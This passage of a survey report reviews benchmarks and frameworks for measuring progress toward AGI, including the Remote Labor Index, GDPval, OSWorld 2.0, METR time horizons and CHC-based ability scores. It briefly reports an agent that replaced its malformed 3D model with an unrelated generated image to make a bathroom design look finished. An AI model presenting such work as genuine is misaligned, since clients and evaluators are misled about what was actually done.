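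- **Nested learning**, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, has different parts of a network change at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to the current material, while the slow parts change rarely and preserve older knowledge. It addresses the cause of forgetting more directly, but its first tests used small models, far from an agent that learns a job.

A 2026 experiment gives an idea of how much more the weights can hold than a page of instructions. Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL.PNG*, compared three ways to teach small vision-language models a task. In the first, GPT-6 Luna wrote a text skill and revised it according to the model's results. The second stored the skill as an image. They started with a plain grey picture and repeatedly adjusted its pixels so that the model, with its weights fixed, became more likely to give the right answers. The third was LoRA,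 a common form of retraining that learns a compact set of changes to the weights. For Google's Gemma 4 E4B, the results were:

| Task | No skill | Text skill | Image skill | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions with web extracts | 61.6% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 77.6% |
| Choosing and using tools | 40.3% | 41.6% | 40.3% | 53.5% |
| Research-level mathematics | 49.8% | 49.8% | 55.2% | 75.7% |
| Planning a trip | 24.7% | 41.2% | 62.5% | 83.2% |

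The 83.2% on trip planning is the most impressive result. Any answer counts as correct in 24.6% of that test, and without a skill the model could do almost none of the rest. The image skill came second on three of the four tasks and uses far less context than text. But people can't read or correct it as they can a note, and it needs the same kind of training examples as LoRA.

Seeth and colleagues' claim that LoRA would help most on every benchmark is nearly right. But on the tool-use task, a text skill written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 brought Nemotron 3 to 40.6%, slightly above LoRA's 39.4%. A model that writes better skills can evidently close some of the gap between text skills and LoRA.

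LoRA's advantage came under favourable conditions. Seeth and colleagues trained the weights before the test, on a prepared set of correct answers for one task at a time, and the scores don't show whether the models got worse at anything else. The small model that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested had to learn from its own attempts as it worked, and records of past attempts helped it more than updating the weights did. The experiments used different models and tasks, but the opposite results make sense, because changing the weights works well with many reliable examples and an agent in a new job starts with very few.

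## Agents on paid freelance and professional work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so tests on real paid jobs are more relevant to that definition than games or puzzles. Two such tests from 2025 gave very different results. The best AI agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, while the best models on OpenAI's GDPval came close to experienced professionals in quality. Scores have risen since, but they still depend heavily on the kind of work and on what counts as success.

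### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, created the Remote Labor Index to measure how often agents can complete whole freelance projects. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They added some projects from other sources and removed unsuitable ones, which left 240 projects.

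Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. In an example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The agent gets a photograph and a table of specifications, and must produce a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. In other projects, clients want animated advertisements, floor plans, sound effects or data charts.

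The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. They acknowledge that an agent could pass every project and still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they excluded.

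Of the projects, 230 are private, and a web search finds none of the briefs, so an agent has to do the job rather than look it up. But a model has presumably seen many logos and floor plans in training, so a new brief is more a new example of a familiar kind of job than a new kind of job.

People judge the results. An evaluator reads the brief, examines the agent's files next to the professional's, and gives the agent's work one of three marks:

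1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is much lower in quality, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

Three evaluators score each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards.

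The reported agreement rate between evaluators was 94.4%, but agreement will be high whenever agents fail almost every project, because evaluators reject nearly everything. Two people who each accepted one project in 40 at random would agree about 95% of the time. The low scores are still believable, because many of the failures were obvious and the researchers audited all the work that evaluators had accepted. But the agreement rate is weak evidence of how well the method handles borderline work, which will become more common as agents improve.

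### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The commercial agent Manus scored highest in October 2025, at 2.5%. That amounts to six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%.

By July 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had these agents at the top:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
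| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a slightly higher score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The score covers only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish.

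Some of the increase probably came from giving the agents more help. For the three newest results, the Center for AI Safety raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. The Center says this loop improved the results because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it doesn't say by how much.

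The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is fairer because both ran in the same harness, Claude Code, although Fable 5's larger budget may have more than offset its higher price. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which may be due to chance.

Fable 5 is not obviously cheaper than a freelancer. If every attempt used the full $150 limit, each accepted project would cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average human price of $633. Attempts will often have cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to check roughly six of them to find one good result.

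Neither organisation appears to have published a score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 5.5, so 15.8% is probably out of date as a measure of what the best agents can do.

### Why evaluators rejected the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that evaluators mentioned in roughly 400 of the early evaluations. A piece of work could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of agents' work |
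|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some agents submitted eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Agents did better at separating vocals from music, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

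Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking closely at the work or trying it out. This fits the weak perception that BabyVision measured, because an agent that cannot see that two lines fail to meet will not correct them, even if it understood the brief.

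Newer agents make better-looking work, which can hide serious faults. One client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the 3D model. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because its prongs were rounded and low-effort.

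The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted this judge to match the human results on older models, then used it to grade newer ones. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed too much of their work: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes in it, and agents are still bad at operating 3D software. These inflated pass rates are a reason for caution whenever one model grades another's work, as Gemini did for SIMA 2.

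### GDPval and its more favourable picture

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks that represent their work, and OpenAI has released 220 of these tasks. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GDPval* that the best models were approaching experts in work quality and improving at a roughly steady rate.

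Much of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from what the agent has to produce. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration. Language models are good at these. The Remote Labor Index has far more projects that end in a video, an audio mix or a 3D model, and the agent has to complete the whole project instead of one part of a job.

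Projects in the Remote Labor Index are also more than twice as long on average as those in earlier comparable tests, but length alone can't explain much of why agents score lower on it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index did not fall as the time a professional needed rose.

How fully a task is specified probably matters more. The instructions for a report can state most of what it must contain, but a brief for an advertisement leaves a lot to the designer's taste. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when given more context, so a model that has to guess what the client wants is at a disadvantage.

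The pass standards also differ. A model can win a blind comparison with flawed work if the professional's is worse, but the Remote Labor Index requires work that is at least as good as the professional's and good enough for a client to accept. Its evaluators also know which version is the professional's, which may make them judge the model's more harshly.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores to go along with greater usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, a criticism that applies to both tests. Most jobs also involve deciding what needs doing, which someone has already done before an agent receives a brief.

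Recent GDPval results are hard to compare with the original ones. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter article, reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, a version from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and beat Fable 5 by more than 100 points. These are Elo scores, which rate models by how often they beat each other. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The scores don't show how often Opus 5 would beat a human expert.

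OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not include a score on GDPval, the company's own measure of economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does give results on other tests of professional work, including 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission doesn't show that the model scored badly, but it leaves readers without a GDPval result for a model that OpenAI's president said had opened an "AGI era".

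The same announcement says Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". Some of its gains on such tests may therefore come from that training, and outsiders can't tell how much.

### OSWorld 2.0 and long tasks on a computer

Each desktop task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, and Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version. The research group XLANG Lab has built a successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes one of them, an expense claim. The agent has to read a guide to an old-fashioned claims website, match receipts to bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email then changes what the agent should claim, and the records contain an inconsistency that it can resolve only by asking the user.

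In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on these tasks, 20.6%. OpenAI has since reported 72.6% for Astra, but the two figures measure different things, so the actual increase is much smaller than 52 percentage points.

| Model | Score | What it measures | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | Tasks fully completed | June, all tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | Partial credit | June, all tasks |
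| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Partial credit | August, offline tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Partial credit | August, offline tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Partial credit | August, offline tasks |

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while partial credit is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that files an expense claim correctly except for one wrong account code could get most of the partial credit and still fail the task.

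Even the partial scores for Opus 4.8 and Astra aren't directly comparable. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a page that tracks results, warns that the August version changed both the tasks and the marking. The fairest comparison is with Opus 5 on the same version, which Astra leads by 2.4 points. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks Astra fully completed. The highest full-completion rate on Steel.dev's list is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

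Opus 4.8 got full credit on 20.6% of tasks and averaged 54.8% overall. It must therefore have averaged about 43% on the tasks it failed, which means many of those attempts fell well short of full credit.

XLANG Lab found that agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate the programs. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The worker and critic in the Remote Labor Index are an attempt to compensate for the same weakness with software that forces the agent to review its work.

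The ten tasks that change while the agent is working come closest to testing flexibility, because the agent has to revise a plan that was right when it started. XLANG Lab counts these changes among the things agents handle worst. However, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got about 45% partial credit on these tasks, compared with about 49% on the whole test. With only ten tasks, a gap that small isn't strong evidence that the changes lowered the scores.

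Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes. This seems to conflict with the Remote Labor Index, where length made no such difference. That is probably because OSWorld 2.0 tasks require carrying information through a series of programs, so a longer task gives the agent more to keep track of. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index vary more in the type of work. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

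### Unpublished research questions

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all remote work would differ from earlier automation. The calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it couldn't do the new jobs those people moved to. An AI that could do all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to learn tomorrow's jobs too. The argument depends on that condition because, as Chollet pointed out, developers can train for any kind of task they know about in advance.

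Research is a better test in this respect, because developers can't train a model on answers that haven't been published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work.

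The agents, which ran on Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. This was a substantial achievement, since it meant building and running experiments for days. But the original authors rejected both results, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents had not made substantial progress toward answering the questions. They repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

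Engineering tasks have clear signs of success, such as a program that runs, and developers have trained models on enormous amounts of engineering work. An agent working on an open-ended question has much less guidance. It has to decide which experiment would be informative and whether a result answers the question, which is close to what cognitive flexibility means here.

The sample is only two papers, and the graders had already found their own answers, so they may have undervalued a different approach. They were also better placed than almost anyone to notice when an agent had missed the point. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because they consider ordinary peer review of AI-written papers too overstretched and unpredictable to be a good test. They call their results early evidence, and they published them before Astra came out.

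### Whether progress in software extends to other work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. On software and research tasks, METR found that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares these tasks with other kinds of work.

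METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, but from very different starting points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons on economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude. In METR's preliminary figures, the horizon for computer use on the original OSWorld was about 100 times shorter than for most other domains.

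Closing a 100-fold gap takes between six and seven doublings. Computer use would reach today's level in software in almost four years if horizons double every seven months, or in a little over two years if they double every four months. Progress could therefore extend to every kind of work while some kinds remain years behind others.

These data are old, because METR published the comparison in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out. At the growth rates it measured, time horizons would have grown five- to sixteenfold by November 2026. The OSWorld figure is especially out of date, since Opus 4.8 now scores 83.5% on the revised version of that test.

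For the more recent *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found mostly gradual improvement across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of the abrupt jumps that would appear if AI mastered one narrow set of tasks at a time. This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to software. But the study included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, which leaves out the video, audio and 3D work in the Remote Labor Index.

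METR's time-horizon measure doesn't fit the freelance projects. It makes sense only if longer tasks are harder, so that a model's success rate drops to half at some length. The Center for AI Safety found no decline in success on longer projects, so it kept reporting the automation rate instead.

Even in software, a long horizon represents less work than it seems to. According to METR, an eight-hour horizon describes what a new employee or outside contractor with little knowledge of the organisation could do in eight hours. An experienced employee may do the same work much faster because they already know the code and the reasons for past decisions. An agent could acquire that knowledge through notes or skill files, but none of these tests measures whether it improves at a job with experience.

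## Scoring models against the range of human cognitive abilities

A test of paid work can show that an agent fails at a job, but not always why. An agent that submits a faulty 3D model may have misread the brief, forgotten an instruction or failed to see the fault. Psychologists deal with a similar problem in people by testing memory, reasoning, perception and other abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores models from 0% to 100% across ten abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

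### Where the ten abilities come from

The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of puzzles about rotating shapes. A statistical method called factor analysis finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together, and psychologists treat each group as evidence of an underlying ability.

CHC arranges these abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a pattern. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top level is general intelligence, which is included because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. The theory draws on more than a century of studies of these abilities, and most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals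 now follow it. Hendrycks's 32 co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near.

*AI Evaluation* (2014) pointed out that CHC's broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI, but asked whether researchers were ready to test for abilities. The task is clear when testing a chess program, but someone testing "reasoning" has to choose tasks to represent it, and the result depends on that choice.

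### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in advanced US school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
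| Working memory | Spot which pictures have appeared before | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech, pick the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
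| Speed | Copy text, press a key when a light flashes | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the points depend on passing a threshold. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a model has to exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills such as rotating shapes and reading clocks. A model that scores 95% on four of them and 79% on the fifth gets neither point. A model with a zero may therefore have narrowly missed the standard rather than lacked the ability altogether.

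GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for perceiving images and video and 2 of the 3 for generating them. It got no points for visual reasoning or for scanning a complicated picture, which is consistent with newer models' trouble with BabyVision. On the auditory tests, it got all 4 points for transcribing speech, 2 of 3 for the quality of its own voice, and none for handling the separate sounds in words, for rhythm, or for music.

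At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, and reflect a wider range of data rather than greater flexibility. Visual processing accounted for 4 of these points, auditory processing for 6, and the parts of working memory that use pictures for 2.

The test closest to cognitive flexibility is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Hendrycks and colleagues use to measure what they call adaptation. The person or model sorts cards without knowing the rule and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and they have to drop the old rule and find the new one. GPT-5 did not meet the standard of fewer than 15 errors. The test is worth only 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, so a model could fail it and still score 99%. GPT-6 Astra worked out hidden rules from feedback in ARC-AGI-3, so it might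 well pass, but that would hardly change its total score.

Both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. In these tests, the model learns something in one session and has to use it in a new one, often after 48 hours' worth of other experience. It might have to recall a phone number, retell a 3,000-word story or encrypt a message with a cipher it has been taught. Testers must turn off external tools such as web search. It is unclear whether this rule covers an agent's own notes, and the answer would decide the score for many current agents.

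In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to current models, which have improved at visual tasks and at learning rules from feedback. Finding their new total would require running the tests, because so many points depend on thresholds.

### How a model can reach 90% with no lasting memory

Suppose a model gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage. Its total is

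(9 × 10) + (1 × 0) = 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system with a kind of amnesia, using the example of an AI office assistant. It would be excellent on its first day, but each following day it would have forgotten the client's name, the corrections it had received and the procedure someone had taught it.

A model with perfect memory and no ability to reason about new problems would also score 90%, as would one that scored 9 out of 10 on everything. These three systems would be useful for very different things. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a model's whole profile along with its total score. They call the profiles of current models "jagged", meaning the models are strong where training data is plentiful and weak in more basic abilities such as memory.

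Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is the wrong way to combine the scores, because it lets a strength make up for a missing ability. He uses a more general kind of average:

combined score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the percentages on the ten abilities, and a lower p makes weak scores pull the result down more. The result is the ordinary average when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p = −1. For scores of 100 and 25, these three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40.

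Fourati then averages the combined score over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score falls to 7% and GPT-5's to 24%. The model with nine perfect scores and no lasting memory would get about 38% by this method, instead of 90%.

This seems closer to how such a model would perform in a job that takes months to learn, but it probably overcorrects. When p is zero or negative, a single zero makes the whole result zero, or nearly zero if the zero is replaced with a tiny positive number, as Fourati does. Such a severe penalty is hard to justify when a model may score zero by narrowly missing a threshold. The range of p from −1 to 1 is also a choice, and a different range would give different scores.

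Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that a version of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, while the ordinary average is much higher. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated tests can be similar by chance.

### Long contexts and search as substitutes for memory

A missing ability can be hard to notice because developers find ways around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and describe two.

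The first is to use a long context in place of lasting memory. A programmer can put an entire codebase into the model's input, and the model will answer as if it knew the project well. But it has to process all of it again in each new session, which takes a lot of computation, and a very long input can make it hard for the model to pick out what matters. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this will not work for jobs that build up days or weeks of context. They suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights might provide lasting memory instead.

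The second is to use search in place of reliable recall. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought one. A model that searches the web may discover this and answer correctly. Without search, the same model might invent a strategy, because it can't reliably distinguish recalled facts from invented ones. To earn the 4 points for avoiding such inventions, a model must give wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a factual test, with search turned off. Neither model earned any of these points. Search also can't retrieve facts that were never on the web, such as what a colleague said last week.

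People use notebooks and search engines too, and an employer may not care where an answer came from. Under OpenAI's definition of AGI, a workaround that gets the job done is good enough. But workarounds may fail on longer or less familiar jobs, and researchers can test for that. Since 2025, agents have learned a long board game with the help of notes, but no experiment has yet shown them improving over weeks of varied work.

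### Whether tests for people suit machines

CHC groups abilities by how they vary among people, and they may not go together in the same way in machines. GPT-5 could pass advanced exams in several subjects but couldn't remember a phone number the next day, a combination that would suggest a medical problem in an adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that decades of use with people don't show that a test measures the same thing in a model. Repeating a list of words is a good test of human memory because the words are gone once the person has heard them. A language model still has them in its context, so the test may measure little more than its ability to copy.

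Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They write that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other tests but may not do so for AI, so they don't give reasoning extra weight. This avoids assuming that a model's reasoning scores predict its other scores, but it doesn't establish that each test measures the intended ability in a model.

Equal weights are also arbitrary. Speed at simple tasks, such as copying text and basic sums, counts as much as reasoning, although few people would call a slow but brilliant system unintelligent. If long-term memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44% (70 × 57 ÷ 90). Hendrycks and colleagues reply that equal weights favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. This is a fair answer for anyone who reads the profile, but it leaves "57% of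 the way to AGI" without a precise meaning.

Developers could also train for the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues have several replies:

- Their definition lists tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time.
- They usually treat a high score on a public benchmark as necessary but not sufficient.
- Evaluators should reword questions or use similar new ones to catch models that have memorised the answers.
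- They keep their own two sets of pattern puzzles private.

These precautions work against memorised answers but do less against practice on the same kinds of puzzle, which was Chollet's concern. A company could generate millions of card-sorting games with changing rules, and its model might then pass without being any better at unfamiliar tasks. Because the choice of tests is left open, two evaluators could also give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and expect readers to judge whether an evaluator was reasonable.

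It is also unclear how a typical educated adult would score. Some thresholds come from human results, but others are well above average. The science exams require a mark that only about the top fifth of candidates reach. The visual tests include generating a short video, which people can't do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone highly proficient in all ten areas, not just anyone with a degree.

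### Google DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring human performance directly. They criticise earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people.

Their framework also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

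- **Perception** and **generation**, which cover taking in information and producing speech, text or movement.
- **Attention**, the ability to focus on what matters.
- **Learning** and **memory**, which they separate because a system can fail to take in new information or take it in and later lose it.
- **Reasoning**, the ability to draw valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition**, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking.
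- **Executive functions**, which include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. This list gives less weight to school subjects and more to learning than the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. It also includes control of a body, which they leave out because they want to measure only the mind.

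Burnell and colleagues propose giving each system private tests that an independent party has checked. A large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system outperforms, and these results would not be combined into a total, which could hide a weakness.

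They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but it would be more unusual than that. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (½¹⁰). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but many people who are above average overall would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

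The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues turn tools off for many of their tests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people will use the system as a whole. They admit that this can make results hard to interpret, since a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. To partly address this, they would give human test-takers the same tools.

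Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, so they give no score to compare with GPT-5's 57%. They say that good tests are particularly lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Google announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly also launched a public competition to create tests for it (*Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026).

Even with those tests, researchers would still need to study how much each faculty matters in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with little social understanding to struggle with tasks that involve people. These predictions are reasonable, but Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to confirm them.

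## The arguments over whether this amounts to movement toward AGI

People who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether AI is approaching AGI, because they differ over what general intelligence requires or what produced the results. Besides Patel's argument that a general system has to keep learning from experience, there are four main arguments, about the breadth of what models can do, the training behind it, models' grasp of the physical world, and whether a network of agents can do what a single model can't.

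### The argument from breadth

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their reasoning, which comes to this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it does well, and not just superficially, across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.
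2. No individual person is perfect or can do everything, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect or universal either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and we should judge machines the same way.
4. Leading models do well across many domains by this standard.
5. Leading models therefore have general intelligence.

To support the fourth premise, the San Diego group describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next level is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal in a mathematical olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which the group doesn't require because so few people achieve it. The group says leading models have reached the first two levels.

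The second premise is hard to dispute, and it answers the objection that models make mistakes. The first premise is more doubtful because it leaves out novelty. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out that researchers originally used "AGI" for systems that can cope with unfamiliar environments and apply what they already know there. A model can be an expert in many domains because its developers trained it in many domains. The paper compares this to a 1960s experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but that didn't show they could reason flexibly about anything else.

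The San Diego group responds to the related objection that models need far more data than children do. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in a single year. The two are equal at chess, but most people would bet on the faster learner at an unfamiliar game, and Chollet's definition of intelligence is about that difference in learning speed.

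Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence because companies can be slow to adopt even a capable system. Their comparison of how people and models rated the reliability of news sources is better evidence. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

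Other critics reject the third premise, that behaviour is enough. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a table of stored answers so large that it could reply to any typed question as a person would. Nobody would call the table intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, arguing that statistical token prediction already explains what language models do, so there is no need to credit them with intelligence. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

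Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But a lookup table works only if someone has stored the answer, and researchers can make that very unlikely by using new tasks. Vannacci's standard seems impossible to meet, because every machine has some mechanism that accounts for what it does, and presumably so does every brain. We can also know that a model learned by predicting tokens without knowing what procedures it learned for predicting them.

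The San Diego group also seems to apply its definition inconsistently. It defines the target as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but calls it anthropocentric bias to require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who could barely move and was plainly intelligent. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, replies that the group's definition was already about what humans can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the group slips from talking about general intelligence to AGI.

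The most helpful evidence would show whether a model's success in familiar domains predicts its success in unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have long studied how people's abilities correlate, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly held their debate without using that work. Researchers could invent several new domains after a group of models had finished training, then give the same tasks to the models and to a broad sample of adults. If models with expert scores elsewhere also did as well as the adults, the breadth argument would be much stronger. The cases so far are mixed. Astra learned new games better than the average tester, while earlier models had expert knowledge but no lasting memory.

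### The argument from coverage

ARC Prize accepts that current models reason well in some domains but argues that people had to prepare those domains first. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for success. The underlying model must know enough about the domain, and the domain must provide an exact way to check answers. Programming meets both, because models have read an enormous amount of code and software can test whether a new program works. The argument is then:

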